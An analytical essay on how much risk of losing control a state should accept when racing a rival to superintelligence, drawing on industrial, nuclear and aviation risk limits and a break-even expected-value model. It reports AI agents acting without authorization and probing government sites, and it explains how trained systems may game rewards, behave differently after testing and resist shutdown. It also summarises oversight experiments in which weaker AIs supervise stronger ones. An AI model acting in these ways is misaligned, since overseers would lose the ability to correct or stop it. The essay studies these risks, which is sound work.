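# How much risk a state should accept in developing superintelligence when a rival may get there first

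## The choice between two dangers

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, but several companies and at least two governments take the prospect seriously. A state that could build it can hurry, which raises the chance that humans lose control of it, or hold back, which raises the chance that a rival builds it first and uses it to dominate everyone else. How much risk of losing control a state should accept therefore depends partly on what it expects the rival to do and on how bad it thinks the rival's victory would be.

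In late 2026 the United States and China are the two main developers of AI, and China's best models are about six months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Developers have reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have acted without authorization. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, paused training of its latest models in September after such incidents, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The heads of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have called for a slowdown, but President Trump says the country will not be "putting on brakes". On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least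 80 alleged incidents, Inc. Russia reports; the company denies neglecting safety.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Some people maintain that AGI already exists. Superintelligence would far exceed AGI and might follow it quickly. Political usage is looser. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) notes that Trump and his officials call AI in general "superintelligence". The word therefore appeared in accounts of Trump's November agreement with Xi Jinping to keep humans involved in military decisions.

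Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or direct advanced AI systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, usable definition, either in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and says that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically qualifies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the much stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report of 2026, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The agent incidents of 2026 fall well short of that, since OpenAI was still able to halt the training and did so.

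People might survive an irreversible loss of control but be permanently marginalized, so "catastrophe" here means either human extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by loss of control. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) instead counts any event that kills at least 100 million people or has comparable moral weight, including wars and deliberate misuse. Two estimates of the probability of "catastrophe" can therefore easily refer to different outcomes.

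Rendall and colleagues give the usual account of how people could lose control of a machine they had built. Engineers train AI by rewarding behaviour, but the reward only stands in for what they want, so capable systems find unintended ways to earn it. Engineers can also see what a system does in training but not why, and a system that behaves well under test may behave differently afterwards. Whatever goal it ends up with, more power, more resources and continued existence would help it achieve that goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would thus have a reason to resist a shutdown, and probably the means. Getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend is known as the alignment problem, and nobody knows how hard it will be to solve. Rose Hadshar, whose 2023 review Rendall and colleagues cite, thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that there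 is none.

### Why the first state might dominate

Rival control means that a rival state dominates the world, or one's own country, using superintelligence that it controls. American writers mostly have China in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the common fear that an authoritarian state with lasting world power could spread human-rights abuses, abolish free elections and entrench totalitarian rule. But the United States can also be the rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that Americans who call for "robust military superiority" through AI give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their own security.

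To dominate, a state would need a decisive advantage, a technological lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Superintelligence might give a state this lead because it could do the work of AI engineers. Each generation of systems would then help to build the next one faster, a loop called an intelligence explosion. Software is also easy to copy, so the number of artificial researchers could grow as they improved. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a decade is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress.

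A state might then use such a lead to develop weapons. If it could find and destroy its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stopped every missile, it would neutralize the rival's nuclear deterrent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known advocate of the United States racing to build superintelligence, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over states without it.

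Each of these steps could fail. Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive military advantage for the sake of argument and ask what it would require. The leap in military capability would have to be sudden, because rivals would catch up or intervene if it were gradual. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman observe that, in theory, the risk of losing control is also highest when capability rises very rapidly. Advocates of racing who fear rival control because they expect explosive progress therefore have reason to fear their own project too.

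Experts tend to disagree about whether the first builder of a superintelligence would stay in control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) distinguishes a "dominance" doctrine, which holds that it would, from an "extinction" doctrine, which holds that it would not. Many who expect the winner to dominate still think there is a significant chance of catastrophe, and some who expect extinction agree that the superpowers will compete, which they think increases the danger.

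### Why safety can cost time

Racing means developing superintelligence as fast as possible to be first, and accepting less safety as a result. Restraint means slowing or stopping development to reduce the chance of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats safety and capability as a trade-off, because checking what a system can do and releasing it in stages lower the risk but slow the work.

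Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the mechanism with a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a capability frontier, the most capable level of AI it has built or released so far, and a safety range, the most capable level it could build or release safely. Capability research advances the frontier, and safety research extends the range. The developer uses evaluations to estimate both, and when the frontier is about to leave the range, it must stop advancing the frontier until safety research catches up. Evaluations are therefore of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

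They also argue that racing leaves less time for safety work. Suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Each generation of AI then stays current for half as long, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work before something more capable replaces it. Researchers can therefore expect to have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Competition also draws people and money away from safety. Some of the necessary work is legal and diplomatic, and faster chips do little to speed up passing laws or negotiating treaties.

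The reply is that safety research needs powerful systems. Results from weak AI may not hold for strong AI, and strong AI could itself do much of the research, so a general slowdown would slow safety research too. Aschenbrenner makes the related point that a state whose AI systems are comfortably ahead of its rival's can use part of that lead time to work on alignment at the critical moment. A state level with its rival has no lead time to use, so on this view racing now makes restraint possible later.

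That is a serious argument, but it works only if the leader uses its lead to pause. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because they see little sign that it worries about alignment. They also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States pulled ahead.

Some safety measures don't help a rival catch up. Joint American and Chinese research on alignment, for example, would improve the odds of keeping superintelligence under control whichever country built it first. Slowing down may also shrink a state's lead less than expected. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers gain so much by following American ones that the United States would probably keep part of its lead if it slowed down. Racing can provoke the rival to race too, in which case it protects the state less than its advocates expect. The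 dilemma is sharpest when a safety measure takes time that the state needs to stay ahead.

### The possible outcomes

Roussel and colleagues reduce the possibilities to three: a "safe win", a "safe loss" in which the rival wins and nobody loses control, and a catastrophe that ruins everyone. A state that wants to set a limit on the risk it accepts needs a more detailed list, because a rival's success can mean quite different things.

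| Outcome | Who directs the most capable AI | Where this leaves the deciding state |
|---|---|---|
| It builds superintelligence first and keeps control | Its own government or developers | Ahead, perhaps dominant |
| It builds superintelligence first and loses control | No human | In a catastrophe, if the loss is permanent |
| A rival is slightly ahead | The rival, with others close behind | Weaker, but independent |
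| A rival is dominant | The rival alone | Under rival control |
| A rival loses control | No human | In a catastrophe, if the loss is permanent |
| No one builds it | No one; only weaker AI exists | Without the benefits or the dangers |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a rival that gets to superintelligence first would rule the world, as people who argue for racing often assume. If AI capability were measured in levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, has said that with the United States only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts". He is right if an intelligence explosion can turn a lead of months into dominance. Otherwise, a state that loses a month gives up some of its advantage but keeps its independence.

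If a rival loses control of superintelligence, Roussel and colleagues call the harm a public cost, because it threatens the developer and its rival alike. A state therefore cannot eliminate its own risk by holding back, and if it believes it is the more careful of the two, it may take this as a reason to go first. But the possibility of losing control also weakens the case for racing, because a rival that loses control of superintelligence cannot use it to rule. The harder superintelligence is to control, the less likely it is that a rival who builds it will end up in charge.

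The outcomes in which humans keep control also have drawbacks. If no one builds superintelligence, people forgo the cures and economic growth it might have brought. That loss may be temporary, because Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware. If the state wins the race and stays in control, whoever directs the system gains enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman consider probably incompatible with democratic checks and balances. They also warn that a state that feared losing the race could attack its rival's data centres, starting a war before either side finished.

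### Four questions

Debates about racing tend to confuse four questions, which invented figures can help separate. Suppose a government believes that racing would bring a 12% chance of catastrophe (10 percentage points from its own project and 2 from its rival's) and an 8% chance of rival control. It believes restraint would bring a 7% chance of catastrophe (3 points from its own project and 4 from its rival's) and a 28% chance of rival control.

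A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm at which an activity may still go ahead, whatever rivals do. A government with a threshold of 1% for catastrophe would find both options unacceptable. Even abandoning its own project would not bring the risk below 1%, because the rival's project alone accounts for 4 percentage points. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also makes no allowance for rivals, but it sets no numerical limit. It calls for a prohibition on development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

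A state deciding whether to race must judge how much extra risk it would accept to prevent rival control. Extra risk is the catastrophe risk that one actor's choice adds to what would exist without it. In the example, racing raises the risk of catastrophe from 7% to 12%, an extra risk of 5 points, and lowers the chance of rival control by 20 points. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might come to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind. The total risk of racing in the example is double-digit, but 7 points of it would exist anyway, so an official who cited only the total would overstate what racing adds.

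A government that weighs the two harms at a fixed rate can use the same rate to decide how much chance of rival control to accept for a lower risk of catastrophe. A ceiling on either harm overrides that rate. In this example, a government that refuses any chance of rival control above 10% must race, and would still have to race if the chance of catastrophe were 50%. One that refuses to add more than 2 percentage points of catastrophe risk must hold back, even if the rival were then certain to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in a note that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage. A government that agreed would accept a large increase in the chance of rival control to avoid a small increase in the chance of extinction.

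The figures cannot settle who has the right to decide how much risk to accept. A catastrophe would harm people in every country, most of whom have no vote in the United States or China. Racing makes it harder to consult even a state's own citizens because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, it rewards speed and secrecy. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In practice, developers still make many of these decisions themselves. When OpenAI paused its training in September, it said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the judgment with the company.

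## How other dangerous activities set their limits

OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its safeguards, but it did not say what probability of an accident would be too high. Regulators of chemical plants, reactors and airliners do set numerical limits. None of them had human extinction in mind, but their figures are the usual starting point for setting a limit on the risk of catastrophe.

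### What a complete limit contains

A complete risk threshold has four parts: the harm, its highest permitted probability, the period or event that the probability covers, and the people who bear the risk. If one part is missing, the number can mean very different things. The government in the earlier example had a threshold of 1% for catastrophe. If that covered the whole development of superintelligence, the total risk would be at most 1%, but if it applied to each year, the risk over 50 years could reach about 40%.

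Yearly risk limits suit a factory that runs for decades. Switching on the first superintelligence looks more like a single event such as a bomb test, but a system that behaves well on its first day might escape control years later. A state would therefore probably need one risk limit for the launch and another for each year of operation.

Regulators also distinguish individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance that one event kills many people. A chemical plant beside a housing estate may pose the same individual risk to its nearest resident as one beside a single farmhouse, but it poses a much larger societal risk. For extinction the two probabilities are equal, because the event would kill everyone.

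AI law and company policy mostly leave out the probability of harm. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk partly by the severity of the harm, which must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law gives no figure for how likely that is. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require a developer to add safeguards or stop. One such threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A developer can test for that ability, but the test does not measure how likely an attack is or how many people would die.

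Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They consider risk thresholds more principled, because risk is what people care about, but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions. They also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is too much.

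### Limits for factories, reactors and aircraft

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives an unusually full account of its reasoning in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which sorts risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", meaning that most people would think them trivial. Those in between are tolerable, which HSE distinguishes from acceptable. People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit and are confident that somebody is controlling it properly. HSE puts the boundary of the broadly acceptable region at a one in a million chance of death per person per year. The table gives HSE's upper limits alongside those of American nuclear regulators and of aviation authorities.

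| Activity | Harm | Highest probability | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in Britain | Death of an individual | 1 in 1,000 a year | Workers |
| Industry in Britain | Death of an individual | 1 in 10,000 a year | Members of the public |
| One major industrial site in Britain | An accident that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | People at or near the site |
| A nuclear power plant in the United States | Prompt death from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents | The average person living nearby |
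| A large airliner | A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Passengers and crew |

HSE based its criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people on the case of Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. The criterion therefore reflects what a particular society was prepared to tolerate, and HSE warns that it applies directly only to major industrial sites. It might not suit other risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

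The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its limits relative to the risks that people near a nuclear plant already face. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of sudden accidental death and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. At the accident rates of the time, the first limit comes to an added risk of about five in 10 million a year. The commission adopted these limits in 1986 as goals for its own regulation, so individual plants do not have to prove they meet them.

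The aviation figure comes from arithmetic in European regulators' certification guidance. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had happened about once in every million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million flight hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them, so each could happen once in a billion flight hours. They also require that no single failure, however improbable, be able to destroy the aircraft, which gives some protection against errors in the calculation.

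Regulators of superintelligence would also have to divide up the risk. If the world could tolerate some total chance of catastrophe, each developer could use only a share of it, and each new system only a share of that. Aviation regulators could count crashes and nuclear regulators could count accidental deaths to judge what people will tolerate, but regulators of superintelligence would have no record of past extinctions to use.

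### As low as reasonably practicable

Employers rarely come near HSE's upper limits. Around 2000, the yearly risk of death was about one in 13,000 for farm, forestry and fishery workers (excluding sea fishing) and one in 21,000 for construction workers, against a limit of one in 1,000. HSE says most British industries do much better than the limits because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. British law also requires employers to keep reducing a risk after it has fallen below the limit.

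The duty is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the test from a 1949 court judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. The employer weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in "money, time or trouble", needed to avert it, and must make that sacrifice unless it is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An employer may therefore have to adopt a measure whose costs exceed its benefits, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. For example, HSE considers it grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

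In most cases inspectors compare the employer's precautions with recognized good practice. If a new technology has none, HSE compares the risk directly with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. The larger the initial risk, the further the sacrifice may have to exceed the benefit before HSE lets an employer omit a precaution. For superintelligence, this would require very expensive safety work. But a state in a race would count lost time as its largest sacrifice, since a three-month delay might halve a six-month lead. The test also sets no upper limit on risk. Engineers who had done everything practicable would meet the ALARP duty even if a 10% chance of catastrophe remained, and only a separate ceiling on risk could stop them.

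A government that wants to move faster can change the duty itself. American nuclear plants have long had to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even where it is already below the legal dose limit. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to replace that principle while keeping the dose limits. Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation ‘as low as is reasonably achievable’* (2026) connects the proposal with President Trump's plan to build reactors faster, partly to power AI. The NRC says it is not lowering the standard for safety, but a plant that meets the dose limits would no longer have the same duty to reduce exposure further. In Britain, HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but says it does not intend to change the principles of its wider framework.

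### From 50 deaths to 8 billion

A limit on individual risk, such as HSE's strictest figure of one in a million a year, cannot distinguish extinction from independent deaths that leave each person with the same yearly risk. Among 8 billion people, a one in a million risk for each person means about 8,000 expected deaths a year. If the deaths were independent, about 8,000 people would die every year, and governments would see the toll and respond. With extinction, nobody would die in almost every year, and then everyone would die in a single year.

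HSE's criterion for large accidents is a better guide. A one in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people amounts to 0.01 expected deaths a year. Suppose that the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so that expected deaths stay at 0.01. Then, for an event that kills 8 billion:

0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000000000125

That is about one in 800 billion a year, or roughly one in a trillion.

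This number is questionable because it extends a judgment about one industrial site to an event 160 million times as deadly. HSE does not claim that its criterion holds over such a range. The proportional rule is also only one option. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants have used a steeper rule, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Applying that rule to HSE's starting point gives a limit of about one in 100 billion billion.

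Other considerations could loosen the limit. People tolerate larger risks for larger benefits, and while a chemical plant serves one company and its customers, superintelligence might cure diseases everywhere and reduce other threats to humanity. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more. However, extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, which a count of present deaths ignores. HSE acknowledges that regulators have no agreed way to weigh irreversible harm to future generations. The calculation also leaves out permanent disempowerment, which people might survive.

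The NRC's relative method gives a much looser limit. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019, from how long humans have already survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below one in 87,000 a year. A tenth of one percent of that is one in 87 million a year, about 9,000 times the limit scaled from HSE's criterion. Even this may be too generous, because the real natural risk could be far smaller than one in 87,000. Regulatory practice therefore supports a very small limit for extinction risk, but two respectable methods disagree widely on how small it should be.

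A state would also struggle to show that it had met such a limit. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that, below a certain level of risk, the chance that the experts are wrong matters more than the figure they calculate. Suppose a safety analysis puts the risk at one in a trillion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in a million. The overall risk is then about one in a billion, a thousand times the calculated figure.

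### Compton and the atmosphere

Scientists faced a similar question in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could get hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. If the reaction sustained itself, it would burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, who directed part of the American bomb programme.

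The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton many years later and published his account in 1959. As she told it, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. The scientists then calculated a figure slightly below that, and the work continued. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a chance of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Some later writers have changed the figure to one in three million, a limit nine times stricter.

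It is doubtful that anyone ever calculated such a probability. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, insisted that the reaction was impossible and that there had never been odds to quote. The technical report on the question, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in 1946, a year after the first test, contains no probability either. They compared the energy that fusion in the air would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were greater at every temperature they considered, so the fire would go out. Yet they thought further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

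Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or Compton may have invented a figure to convey that the danger was very small. The calculated risk supposedly came out just under the limit, which is suspicious. The story is therefore weak evidence for three in a million as a precedent, but better evidence that a responsible official thought there should be some limit, even in a war against a rival he believed was working on the same weapon. Compton's 1956 memoir is more absolute than Buck's interview. He wrote that nobody should build a bomb unless the scientists could show firmly that it would not ignite the air or the sea, and that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

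### Collider risks

The physicist Adrian Kent examined a later case in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004). Before an American laboratory started a new heavy-ion collider in 2000, some people worried that collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Two groups of physicists derived upper bounds on the danger from the fact that cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions in space for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived.

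One group, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, put the chance of catastrophe below two in 100 million and considered that reassuring. Kent multiplied this bound by the world's population, then 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. No one would approve a physics experiment that was likely to kill 120 people. The most cautious bound from the other group, led by Wit Busza, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Kent calculated that a bound consistent with existing radiation policy would be about one in a million billion a year. That figure gave no weight to future generations, and he thought the limit could reasonably be many times lower if they were counted.

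The real risk could have been lower than the upper bounds, which limits Kent's criticism. It may well have been zero, because physicists had separate theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not form at all. Kent objected to people presenting the bounds as reassuring on their own. A developer of superintelligence is in a weaker position than either group, because it has no evidence from billions of years of similar natural events.

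### Numbers proposed for AI

Few people have proposed a numerical limit for AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave one in December 2025 in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. He wanted companies to prove they could keep the annual risk of losing control below one in 100 million, which he described as in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He complained that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. The comparison with reactors is loose, because the NRC's objective for prompt deaths is about 50 times less strict. But a reactor accident threatens one region, so a tighter limit for a worldwide danger makes sense.

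To compare the figures, assume that each catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today.

| Limit | Highest probability | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, as Buck reported him | 3 in a million, for one test | 24,000 |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" individual risk | 1 in a million a year | 8,000 a year |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million a year | 80 a year |
| HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, scaled in proportion | About 1 in a trillion a year | 0.01 a year |
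| Kent's figure from radiation policy | About 1 in a million billion a year | 0.000008 a year |

Koessler and her co-authors give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of a stated amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. Such a rule limits extra risk, but they leave others to choose the figures.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark introduced the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of an extremely powerful AI. It is an estimate of risk that can be compared with a limit. To study whether weaker, trusted AI systems could supervise stronger ones, they measured how often the supervisor won four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, as the gap in ability grew. They then modelled a chain in which each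 system supervises a slightly stronger one. For a gap at which the weaker chess player would expect to score about 9%, their best chain succeeded about half the time in the debate game and less than 15% of the time in the others. Tegmark has put the Compton constant for a race to build such systems above 90%. The games don't establish that number, because missing one flaw in a test is very different from losing control of the world. They do show that one popular plan for control is far from achieving a failure rate of one in 100 million.

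Official rules have so far not set a limit on how much risk AI developers may accept. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to set their own criteria for accepting serious risks. These criteria must refer to what a model can do and may include estimates of risk, but the code sets no maximum probability of harm.

### When stopping does not remove the danger

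All the regulators' limits assume that somebody can refuse the activity and be safe from it. Closing a chemical plant, for example, removes the risk that it will explode. HSE is stricter about new housing near hazardous plants than about existing homes, because refusing permission costs little compared with altering what is already built. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so the same reasoning would seem to favour a strict limit.

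Advocates of racing can object that refusing would bring its own losses and dangers. In the earlier example, if the state holds back, the rival's project alone brings a 4% chance of catastrophe, and the chance of rival control rises. A limit borrowed from industry would assume a safe alternative that the state does not have. Nuclear policy gives this objection some support. In 1986 the NRC also asked that the risks of nuclear power be no greater than those of other practical ways to generate electricity, since people without a reactor would still need electricity from another source.

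A limit on extra risk partly answers the objection, because it counts only the risk that the state's own choice adds. But racing still far exceeds the proposed limits in the example, where it adds 5 percentage points of risk, millions of times Russell's yearly limit.

Rivalry also does not make the project safer. If a system has a 10% chance of escaping control, that chance is no lower when a rival is building one too, and haste may well increase it. Rivalry changes the consequences of refusing to build it. Under HSE's scheme, avoiding the harm from refusing is a benefit of the project, and benefits can justify a risk only in the tolerable region. Above that region, HSE would forbid the activity unless there were "exceptional reasons" to keep it, although it accepts that what people tolerate may differ "in peace or war". A government could claim that exception for superintelligence, but it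 would have to concede that its project fails every ordinary standard of safety and argue that the rival's victory would be bad enough to justify it anyway.

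## The break-even calculation

A government that sets aside ordinary safety standards because a rival's victory would be worse must say how much worse, and how likely that victory is. It can then use expected value to set a limit on the risk it accepts. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The break-even risk is the catastrophe risk at which racing and restraint have equal expected value, so a state that follows this method should race only if the actual risk is lower.

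### Deriving the limit

Suppose a safe win, in which the state builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0. Rival control has some value v on the same scale, which a government can find for itself by imagining a gamble. If it would find certain rival control exactly as good as an 80% chance of a safe win and a 20% chance of catastrophe, its v is 0.8. If it thinks rival control is worse than catastrophe, its v is negative.

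Suppose that racing guarantees that the state builds superintelligence first, but brings catastrophe with probability p. Racing is then worth 1 − p. If the state holds back, the rival builds first with probability q. Otherwise the state gets there in its own time and wins safely. The rival may also lose control of its system, with probability r. Restraint is therefore worth:

(1 − q) + q(1 − r)v

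Racing is better when 1 − p is larger than this, which rearranges to:

p < q[1 − (1 − r)v]

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. The values in the table are invented to illustrate the formula. In the second row, restraint is worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9, so racing is better only if its risk of catastrophe is below 10%.

| Chance that the rival builds first (q) | Chance that the rival loses control (r) | Value of rival control (v) | Break-even risk |
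|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 75% |
| 50% | 30% | 0.8 | 22% |

The decision depends on v as well as on the risk of catastrophe. At a risk of 30%, a government with a v of 0.8 should hold back and one with a v of 0.2 should race, even if they agree on every probability. The break-even risk is twice as high at a v of 0.8 as at 0.9, and few officials could say with confidence which of the two is theirs. The 75% in the fourth row requires an extreme view. A government with a v of −0.5 would prefer certain catastrophe to a contest it had less than a one in three chance of winning.

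Belief in a reckless rival raises the break-even risk from 10% to 22%, because holding back then carries a 15% risk of catastrophe (half of 30%), as the last row shows. A state that races at the break-even risk therefore adds 7 percentage points to the risk it would face by holding back, compared with 10 points if the rival is careful. So a government that thinks its rival is reckless should accept more total risk but less added risk, because some of the rival's victories would end in catastrophe rather than domination.

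The argument that somebody will build it anyway is the limiting case of this calculation. It assumes that the rival is certain to build superintelligence and is exactly as likely to lose control of it (q = 1 and r = p). The risk of catastrophe is then the same whether or not the state races, so the state should race however high the risk is, as long as it would rather win than lose. This conclusion follows from the assumptions, but they don't hold if the rival might also hold back or if racing makes the state's own system more dangerous than the rival's would have been.

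### When racing may not win

The formula overstates the case for racing because it assumes that a state that races always wins. Suppose the state wins only 70% of the time, and that catastrophe has probability p whoever wins. With v at 0.8, racing is worth 0.94(1 − p). Restraint is still worth 0.9 if q is 50% and r is 0, so the break-even risk falls from 10% to about 4%. If racing wins only half the time, the same as restraint, the break-even risk is zero.

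A win may also not last. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks what a state gains by beating its rivals to AGI if it then lets them catch up. If their catching up reduced the value of any safe win from 1 to 0.9, the break-even risk in the 10% example would fall to about 6%, even if a state that raced always got there first.

The government in the earlier example expected a 12% chance of catastrophe and an 8% chance of rival control if it raced, and chances of 7% and 28% if it held back. By the same method, racing has an expected value of 0.80 + 0.08v and restraint has one of 0.65 + 0.28v, so the government should race if its v is below 0.75.

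### How much rival risk to accept for safety

A government can also start from the safety it would gain by waiting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk", but that a slowdown must not let China overtake.

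He does not attach numbers to this, so take an invented case. Racing wins for certain but carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, which makes it worth 0.8. Waiting cuts the risk to 5%, whoever builds superintelligence in the end, but gives the rival a chance x of getting there first. Waiting is then worth 0.95[1 − x(1 − v)], which is at least 0.8 as long as:

x ≤ 0.158 ÷ (1 − v)

If rival control is as bad as catastrophe (v = 0), the state should accept up to about a 16% chance of rival control. At v = 0.5, it should accept up to about 32%. At v = 0.9, the limit is above 100%, so the state should wait even if the rival would then be certain to win.

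Anyone who gives v a definite value, however low, should accept some chance of rival control in exchange for a large enough cut in the risk of catastrophe. If Amodei means that the United States must not fall behind under any circumstances, he is capping the chance of rival control, and this calculation can't justify a cap. But he may only mean that the United States should protect its lead while it slows down, since he also supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Those restrictions would lower x and so make waiting more attractive.

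### People who state the trade

Officials rarely give values for all the terms. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*) and has argued that the United States must not lose its lead. These statements suggest a low v and a high q, but without a value for p they cannot justify racing at any particular level of risk. Compton's statement that it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity implies a v very close to 1, while the slogan "Better dead than Red" implies a v below 0.

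The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* attributes something like the second attitude to states in general. It argues that they will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they regard guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. If defeat is guaranteed and worse than catastrophe, q is 1 and v is negative, which puts the break-even risk above 100%. A state with those beliefs would race even if it were sure that racing would end in catastrophe.

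*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models a similar predicament, and its payoffs do not support such a low v. The first player to deploy AGI gains a prize V if the system is aligned, while a misaligned system causes a worldwide loss D. The loser of a winner-takes-all race gets roughly nothing, but avoids D if the winner's system is aligned. Ignoring the cost of investment, v is therefore D ÷ (V + D), which cannot be negative. It is 0.5 if D equals V, and approaches 1 as D grows.

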